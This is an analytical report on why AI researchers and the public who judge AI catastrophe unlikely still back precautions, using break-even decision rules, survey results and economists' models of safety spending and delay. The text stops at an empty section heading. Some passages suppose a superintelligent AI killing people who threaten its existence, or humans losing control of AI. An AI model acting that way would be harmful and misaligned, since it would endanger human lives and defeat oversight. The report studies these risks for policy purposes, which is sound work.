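# Why people who think an AI catastrophe unlikely often support strong precautions

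## When a low probability and a strong precaution conflict, and when they do not

Many people think artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but still support expensive or restrictive measures against one. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, and 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have more priority.

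Whether a researcher's 5% estimate of catastrophe conflicts with support for a strong precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is, how much of the danger it would remove, how bad the outcome would be and what the researcher meant by 5%. The researcher could be confused, since someone 95% sure that the worst will not happen seems to have little reason to ask for much. But the researcher could also be like a homeowner who insures against fire without expecting one.

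### Credence and p(doom)

The 5% is a credence, meaning the probability a person assigns to a claim, whether or not there are past frequencies to base it on. There are no past AI extinctions to count, as an insurer counts house fires, and the journalist Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the AI industry's favourite statistic has no data behind it. That is true, but people have had to act on such numbers before. The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, gives the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere and then decide whether to go on. He would have had to make that decision even if he had declined to give a number.

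A fairer complaint is that these probabilities are imprecise. Inside an AI laboratory, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The gap between one person's 5% and another's 10% may therefore mean very little, though the gap between 5% and 0.01% probably means something.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People define doom differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent disempowerment as meanings in use, along with individual estimates from under 0.01% to 99.9%. Estimates also differ in their time spans and conditions, as do three recent figures from people in the field that the mathematician Klainerman (2026) collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*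 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% and no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three therefore can't be ranked by pessimism from these numbers alone.

The proviso in Williams's figure matters because someone who expects governments to step in may give a low probability on the strength of the precautions they expect. Some forecasters appear to reason this way. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some participants doubted that an AI catastrophe would reach the scale in question, since they expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. Such a forecaster can consistently support those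 rules, because a precaution should be judged by the risk without it. Kestin and Soares (2026) included that condition in their question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, telling respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

Whether an expert thinks a disaster unlikely also depends on its size. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Catastrophic risk covers lesser disasters, but studies define it differently, and the definition greatly affects the estimates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel about several definitions. The median expert estimate was a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median by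 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. An expert who holds both views thinks the smaller disaster more likely than not and the larger one improbable, and could want strict testing of AI systems because of the smaller one alone.

### The break-even probability

A simple rule from decision theory shows when a low credence supports a costly measure. Suppose there is a probability *p* of a loss *L*, and a precaution that costs *C* would remove a fraction *r* of that risk. The precaution is worth its cost when

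*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The left side is the expected loss that the precaution averts. Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability, the credence above which the precaution is worth having:

*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

If *L* is 100 years of a society's income and *r* is 0.1, meaning the precaution removes a tenth of the danger, then a measure costing 1% of one year's income breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 0.01 / (0.1 × 100), or 0.1%. A measure that makes society forgo five years' income breaks even at 5 / (0.1 × 100), or 50%. The 100 is a round number for illustration. Economists derive such figures from the value of a statistical life, the sum governments use to price small reductions in the risk of death.

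A person with a credence of 1% should therefore support the measure that costs 1% of a year's income and oppose the one that costs five years' income. That person should pay at most a tenth of a year's income, or about five weeks' worth, to remove a tenth of the risk. For the researcher who said 5%, the limit is half a year's income. Nobody proposes to spend anything like that on safety research, so on these figures "5%" and "much more" are consistent.

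The result depends heavily on *r*. If a ban on dangerous AI worked perfectly, *r* would be 1, and the measure costing five years' income would break even at 5%, the researcher's own figure. If rivals evaded most of it and *r* were 0.02, the break-even point would be 250%, which no credence can reach, so the ban would never be worth it. Two people who both say 5% can thus disagree about a ban only because they differ on whether it would work. Someone who thinks a ban would put less careful developers ahead believes *r* is negative, and will oppose the ban however high the risk.

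The loss *L* raises a different problem. A person who counts the lives of all future generations might set *L* at 10,000 years of income or far more, and the break-even probability falls in proportion. If *L* is high enough, nearly any measure passes the rule at nearly any credence, so the rule offers little guidance.

The cost of going without advanced AI, *C*, depends on how good advanced AI would be. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. The planner pays large sums to lower the risk of extinction even when that risk is small, and may prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk cannot be reduced to zero. If human well-being rises without limit as consumption grows, the planner may choose to build it after all, because the gains may outweigh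 the expected loss from extinction, but will still pay for safety. The argument for spending on safety therefore looks more robust than the argument for abstaining, which depends on whether well-being has a limit, something pollsters do not ask about.

Few researchers have asked people both how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put both questions to 111 US national security practitioners between April and July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes the second figure as the risk respondents would accept to keep pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own threshold. But only one in four gave a double-digit probability to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. If much the same people answered all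 these questions, at least a third of them put the probability below 10% and still consider it at or above the limit of what they would accept.

This evidence is useful because it concerns individuals. A group can have a low median credence and a large majority for precautions even if the people with low credences are mostly the ones who voted no. But the sample is a weak point. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and they warn that the sample may over-represent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

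### Precautions in order of cost

Because the break-even probability rises with *C*, saying that someone "supports precautions" means little without specifying which ones. The least demanding is to endorse a priority. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of US voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreeing commits nobody to spending anything, so almost any credence above zero is enough to justify it.

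Funding for safety research comes next. The sum is known in advance, and a government can stop paying. Testing and licensing impose a larger burden. Developers have to comply, releases come later, and small firms may find the rules harder to bear than large ones do, but development of the technology still continues.

A pause stops development at least for a time, and society forgoes whatever growth or medical progress the delayed systems would have brought. The strongest precaution is a ban with no fixed end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something close to this and argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Society would have to pay to enforce such a ban, in addition to losing the benefits of the systems it prevents.

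In this report a strong precaution means a measure with a substantial cost or restriction, such as large public spending, licensing, a pause or a ban. These are only roughly in order of cost, since a one-month pause could easily cost less than a heavy licensing regime. Pollsters sometimes combine measures of very different strength. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing *or* stopping work on the most advanced systems. The break-even probabilities for a slight slowdown and a full stop can differ a hundredfold, so the combined figure gives little idea of how much cost those researchers would accept.

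### Four explanations and what each predicts

The most charitable explanation is that people are making sound decisions. They support precautions whose drawbacks are smaller than the expected loss averted, even if they don't calculate it formally. If so, support should fall as measures become more burdensome, and support for any given measure should be higher among people who think a catastrophe more likely. The headline finding of a September 2026 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, is consistent with this, since Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is thin evidence on its own, because people who favour the middle option on any list would produce the same result. A better test is whether support rises with the probability people assign to catastrophe.

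A framing effect occurs when the wording or format of a question, rather than its content, changes people's answers. Grace and colleagues found a large one when they asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave some researchers fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. If format affects answers about catastrophe in the same way, the 5% may be partly a product of the question's format, and respondents may have no stable credence that could conflict with their support for precautions.

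Survey answers can shift because the alternatives differ, which is not a framing effect. In a June 2026 survey of likely US voters, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was mandatory standards, and 63% chose a ban when the alternative was no regulation. A voter who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, could consistently choose standards in the first case and a ban in the second. A test for framing effects has to change the wording while keeping the options the same.

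Hedging has two senses, and they lead to different expectations. Insurance hedging means making a limited sacrifice now to be protected if one's best guess is wrong. This is the break-even rule in everyday terms, with a preference for measures that keep options open. For example, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI research but does not ask for a slowdown now. Building the tools requires a fairly small sacrifice, and the large one comes only if somebody uses them.

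Reputational hedging means taking a public position that will look acceptable however things turn out. An executive who calls catastrophe unlikely but also calls for regulation can point to one remark or the other whatever happens. If this is the motive, support should disappear once the measure would burden the supporter, for instance when a bill would bind the executive's own company. The burden on society doesn't test for this motive, because endorsing a ban takes no more effort than endorsing a research grant. Hedging is also a poor explanation for support from anonymous respondents, who have no public reputation at stake.

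Finally, people may support a precaution because of other harms, such as lost jobs, misuse of AI by criminals or hostile states, or distrust of the companies. If *B* is what the precaution is worth against those harms, it is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* + *B* > *C*, and the break-even probability drops to (*C* − *B*) / (*r* × *L*). If a licensing law costs 1% of a year's income and prevents fraud worth 2%, a person who considers extinction by AI impossible should still vote for it. If other harms are the main reason for support, support should be about as strong among people whose p(doom) is near zero as among everyone else, and it should rise with people's worries about work, misuse or corporate power.

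In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 72% of the practitioners ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI, so even some of those past their own threshold for catastrophic risk may want limits mainly because of misuse. But misuse could itself be catastrophic. Some definitions of doom include a terrorist group's use of an AI-designed virus, while others class it as an "other harm."

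These explanations can all be true at once, even of one person. A voter might want licensing mostly because of job losses and put the chance of catastrophe at 5% because the questionnaire asked for a percentage, and that 5% could still be high enough to justify licensing. The eight cases that follow test different predictions. The cost of the measure varies in some, the wording of the question varies in others, and in a few the supporters had something of their own to lose.

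## An economist's calculation: how much a 1% risk is worth paying to avoid

The Stanford economist Charles Jones doesn't think AI is bound to end in disaster, but he told Gilson (2026) in an interview that even a 1% chance would justify economically large measures. "You don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want to act, he said. The argument comes from Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which in effect puts real prices into the break-even rule, using the method that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

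### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total that many people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, not what one person would pay to escape certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use about $10 million per life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

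Jones multiplies that figure by the risk from AI. Removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $86,000. The amount exceeds a year's income because it reflects the value of a whole remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the payment over that time, at 5–10% of income a year. The calculation leaves out future generations, and its 1% risk is well below the 5% median estimate that AI researchers gave.

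However, $100,000 is only a ceiling, because it is the value of removing the entire risk. The calculation doesn't show whether money can remove it.

Jones uses Covid-19 to check whether societies really pay such sums. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If AI is at least that dangerous, a similar sacrifice seems reasonable. In 2020, Jones and two colleagues estimated that society would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

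The comparison is only suggestive. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of the paper, adds that people who stayed at home in 2020 mostly protected themselves, and that a government buying vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that pays to prevent human extinction protects everyone else equally, so its own citizens have less reason to pay.

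### How the spending condition works

To get from a ceiling to a budget, Jones needs to know how much risk each dollar removes. Suppose people have income *y*, spend *x* on reducing the risk and consume the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. If they survive, they enjoy a future worth *V*, already discounted to the present. They choose *x* to maximise

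*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × *V*

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being they get from consumption now. At the best choice, the last dollar does equal good in either use:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × *V*

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the extra chance of survival which that dollar buys, times the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c*, and writing *s* for the share of income spent on mitigation gives

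*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

"Effectiveness" here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The risk is 1%. Dividing a $10 million value of life by average annual consumption of $56,000 gives about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

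Jones describes these as lower bounds, but he puts question marks beside the first two. The January 2025 draft of *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", and by March he had softened this to "could be optimal". The caution is right, because the effectiveness of spending depends on how much people already spend, and in some cases the best amount is nothing.

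### The calibrated results, and a problem with them

The full model assumes a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. For a risk half as large, the figure is 8.3%. Both figures are the same in the January draft and the March version from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

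| Assumption | Optimal spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one further generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2% and varying the other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero. By his formula, spending nothing is best when the risk is very small, say 0.1%, or when mitigation is about a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

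These percentages seem inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. Even the first dollar spent reduces the risk by an amount worth only around 40 cents. Spending a year's GDP costs $86,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The recommended programme of spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years looks even worse, because it costs about $136,000 per person and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000.

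The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The equations measure the value of life in years of consumption but measure spending as a share of a ten-year period, so a dollar of spending counts at about a tenth of its cost. Jones's test for whether to spend anything has the same problem. He multiplies the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by what removing that risk is worth (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, and because this is above 1, he concludes that society should spend. But the length of the period doesn't change the size of a year's GDP, so the 10 should be left out, which lowers the result to 0.3. Since this is below 1, the best spending in the baseline is zero when the units are consistent.

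The simpler estimate is the more defensible one, provided it is read as a total. If effectiveness is 0.01, people should pay about 1% of the $100,000 ceiling, or $1,000 each. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion in total, or $34 billion a year over a decade. Lashkari's conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, compare this $1,000 with the calibrated answer of about 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

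Much of Jones's practical conclusion can be supported without the model. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years, about $3.1 trillion, would have to lower a 1% risk to about 0.91%. Jones's baseline assumes, quite pessimistically, that spending does little to reduce the risk, and the first $100 billion would achieve only about 40% of the reduction needed to justify it. If early spending is several times more effective than that, as it might be in a field that has had little money so far, the $100 billion is easily worth spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls this sum, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify.

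A 1% credence can therefore justify a very large safety budget if someone can show that the money would produce modest results, but it doesn't by itself justify spending 15.8% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this argument to one based on the value of all future generations, because that one would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive, and a democratic government therefore couldn't follow it.

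### Paying for safety and stopping AI are different decisions

All of this assumes that AI development goes ahead. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), examines whether it should, when it could bring rapid growth but could also kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off.

Economists call this the curvature of utility, and in Jones's model a number γ measures it. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With γ = 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a limit.

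In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it is used. With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%.

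The one-in-three figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk, though. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones values a year of life at six times annual consumption, so a 1% risk of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% that AI adds, but a 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%.

A second version replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept.

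| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle column shows why curvature matters so much. With γ = 2, one can scale well-being so that it is 6 today and 7 with infinite consumption. Society would be risking 6 to gain 1, which is worth doing only if the risk is below one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of that gain, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. More wealth cannot raise this limit, because the calculation already assumes infinite consumption.

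Longer life can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because someone who already has plenty gains little from more money but a lot from more years. Jones points out that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. To a person who only wants to avoid dying, death from cancer and death from AI are equally bad. If AI would halve the death rate in the model, and so raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, accepting an extinction risk of more than one in four is worthwhile even with γ = 3.

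Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% would go ahead with AI in every cell of this table. At 5%, someone with γ = 2 or 3 would not go ahead if AI brings only growth, but would if it also halves mortality. So the same person can want far more spending on safety and oppose a permanent ban without contradiction.

Lashkari cites studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which imply a curvature (γ) of only about 0.3 to 0.8. That would make people more willing to gamble than any row of the table. Jones replies, in effect, that a γ at or below 1 implies society should take any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. I doubt many voters would accept that implication either, but his objection concerns an extreme case, and the measurements come from ordinary ones.

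The model also artificially limits society to two choices, using the AI or doing without it permanently. Jones notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better. Houlden extends *The A.I. Dilemma* to include growth from sources other than AI and a pause for safety work, and finds that these weaken the case for accepting high risks.

### Where the case for spending is weakest

The least certain input is how effective the spending would be. For a vaccine or a crash barrier, an agency can estimate how many deaths a dollar prevents. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI safety research. Jones's elasticity of 0.01 is a guess, and so is his assumption that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Lashkari says that even the nature of the investment is unclear, and that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. If so, adopting them would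 also mean losing some of the growth and medicine that AI would have brought, which makes paying for safety harder to separate from slowing AI down.

The economist Joshua Gans centres his reply on this. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. His prediction may be right, but it doesn't fully answer Jones, because a society can fail to buy something that is worth the price, particularly when AI companies keep the profits and everybody shares the danger. It wouldn't answer Jones at all if research or testing could lower the risk by even a few thousandths of a percentage point for $100 billion.

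Gans also doubts the 1%. He says the standard story is that a superintelligent AI would kill people because they threatened its existence, but argues that people have no reason to threaten something so useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly objects that work like Jones's assumes misaligned AI would do harm without examining its incentives. This is a fair point about one route to disaster, but it doesn't apply to a terrorist group with an AI-designed virus, which is one of Jones's two scenarios. Gans himself wants more attention to malicious use.

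Another weakness is that the calculation applies a price for small risks to a large one. Most people who'd pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death couldn't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because they don't have it. Scaling the price in proportion gives $100,000 for a 1% risk, which already exceeds a year's income, and each further dollar is harder to give up than the last. Jones's full model allows for this, which is one reason its baseline gives 15.8% when his linear shortcut gives 40%. The $100,000 figure doesn't, so it is probably too high, though the overestimate is much smaller for someone paying $1,000 towards a small reduction in risk.

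Many people think extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, since it ends everything that would have come later. Chevalier tests this view against what governments have actually paid for defence against asteroids. By her rough count, the United States spent about $3 billion and cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That works out at $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people who will be ten years older when the danger arrives.

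Even at $0.75 million, removing a 1% risk would be worth $7,500 per person, or $2.5 trillion for the country. Low spending may also be a mistake rather than a considered preference. Chevalier reports that in a 2023 survey, 60% of US adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. She suggests the public may find low probabilities hard to judge, and that each country may leave others to pay. She nevertheless says Jones's main conclusion, that society should be investing significantly, seems "incontrovertible".

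*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) offers a different reason for underspending. People who think humanity may not survive have less reason to sacrifice for the future, so a greater threat can make them more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it. If this effect is strong, support for long-term precautions may not rise steadily with p(doom), which complicates any test that assumes it does.

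A project can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money. The best health charities in poor countries save a life for something like $5,000, so $100 billion would save 20 million people at that price. To save as many in expectation, the same amount spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point, roughly 80 times the reduction that justified the spending at American prices. Health charities couldn't absorb $100 billion at $5,000 a life, and the US government doesn't normally choose between the two. But a philanthropist does, and for one who gives no weight to future generations, a 1% risk isn't enough to show that AI safety is the better use of money.

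### When waiting is worth more than its price

Someone who expects AI to turn out well on balance may still have good reason to delay it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed, for the development of wild land, that an irreversible step is worth less when better information is on its way, because it removes the chance to use that information.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 80. Using it today has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, which is better than the 0 from abandoning it. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is safe but reduce the benefit from 10 to 9, society would use it only if it proved safe, and the expected value of waiting would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

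The advantage disappears if either condition fails. If society learns nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 80 = 0.1, and going ahead is better. If society can withdraw a dangerous technology after a year, losing only 5, going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is also better than waiting. Someone can therefore support a pause without a high p(doom), but only if they believe that the harm would be permanent and that society would learn from the pause.

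In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, society learns about the dangers over time, and the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological progress is a reason for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Companies that don't bear the full damage won't choose the right pace on their own.

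Gans (2024) disputes where the information comes from. Some harms, such as whether AI will replace workers, are hard to assess until people use the systems in real markets, so a delay would postpone the learning along with the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises the argument that slowing down makes no sense in such cases if society can later withdraw the AI or repair the damage, though this conclusion can change if the harm is irreversible. The argument seems right for job losses but wrong for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Useful information about extinction risk has to come from laboratory tests, weaker systems and smaller accidents, so a pause that also stopped those would be much less useful.

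Delay means losing lives as well as income. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He supposes that it could keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

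These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom finds that some delay is often best, typically less than ten years. If the initial risk is low, he favours launching as soon as possible, though very rapid safety progress may justify waiting a couple of months. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". Bostrom counts only people now alive, and acknowledges that much longer delays can be best if future generations are counted too.

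At his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or three-quarters of 1% of humanity. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many living people as would die because of it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to believe that the delay removes three-quarters of it, while for someone who puts it at 5%, removing about a seventh would be enough.

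The price falls if AI's medical advances are smaller or take decades to arrive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones expects large benefits to come slowly, because even when AI speeds up most steps in a process, people still have to wait for the slowest one. A new drug, for instance, still needs trials and factories. Harms can come quickly, because an attacker may need only one weak point.

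## AI researchers: a median of 5% and a call for more safety research

The 5% median comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine learning journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They offered each person $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded.

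That is a reasonable rate for a survey of this size, but people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. If so, that doesn't seem to explain the 5% median. Only about 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the survey's methods, those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median as everyone else. Researchers in industry answered less often than academics, but both groups had a median of 5%.

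A bigger problem is that the answers predate nearly all of the AI systems now in use. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". It's hard to guess what they will show. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. Perhaps researchers don't think the risk depends much on when such machines arrive, or perhaps many people write "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

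### Four questions about roughly the same disaster

AI Impacts asked every respondent a general question about the long-run impact of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents had to assume that such AI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Nearly all of them also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

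| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

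Answers to the control question and the first extinction question were not very different, although the medians were 10% and 5%. People tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once the share answering 10% or more reaches half. That share was 51% on the control question and 47% on the first extinction question.

The means are harder to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Yet the question about losing control has the higher mean, as it did in 2022, and with this many answers chance is an unlikely explanation. The general question also has a lower mean than any of the extinction questions, although "extremely bad" should cover extinction as well as other outcomes. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered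 the mean. Wording and format therefore change the means by a factor of about two, though a difference of that size would seldom decide whether a precaution is worth having.

On each question the mean is well above the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The gap does not affect whether an individual researcher is being consistent, since people deciding what to support should use their own probability estimates. It does matter to a government that consults researchers as a group. If officials consider each respondent equally likely to be right, they should use the mean. A precaution with a break-even probability of 10% would then be worth taking, because the mean is 16%, even though the median is 5%.

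The 16% mean, though, reflects how high the pessimists' answers are and is barely affected by how low the optimists' are. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) illustrates this property of the mean with two imaginary experts. If they say 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first expert's answer is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Averaging the odds geometrically gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second.

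All these figures cover more than literal extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is extinction and how much is disempowerment or some other very bad outcome, and that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland used a wider definition of catastrophe in a 2026 study of 272 researchers, and the estimates were higher, as one would expect from the definition alone.

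### Whether the same researchers hold both views

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked a random half of its respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. Of that half, 34% said "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same", and 8% "less" or "much less".

Grace and colleagues don't report how people with low estimates of the risk answered the question about safety research, and Adamczewski's reanalysis is about the timing of AI progress. The apparent conflict between a median risk estimate of 5% and a 70% majority for more safety research is therefore an inference from two separate results.

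Still, the most worried researchers are too few to make up the 70% by themselves. On the general question, 62% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. If 70% want more safety research, the two groups must overlap by at least 32% of all respondents. So at least half of the researchers below 10% want more safety research, allowing for some sampling error. For the 42% who gave less than 5%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about three in ten. The true shares could be much higher.

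The anonymised answers are public, and about 1,300 people answered both questions, so anyone could calculate exact figures to replace these minimums. It would be most useful to compare people who put the risk at 0% or 1% with everyone else. If about 65% of the first group wanted more safety research, their support could hardly depend on fear of extinction, whereas a figure of only 30% would mean that the fear matters a great deal.

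### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

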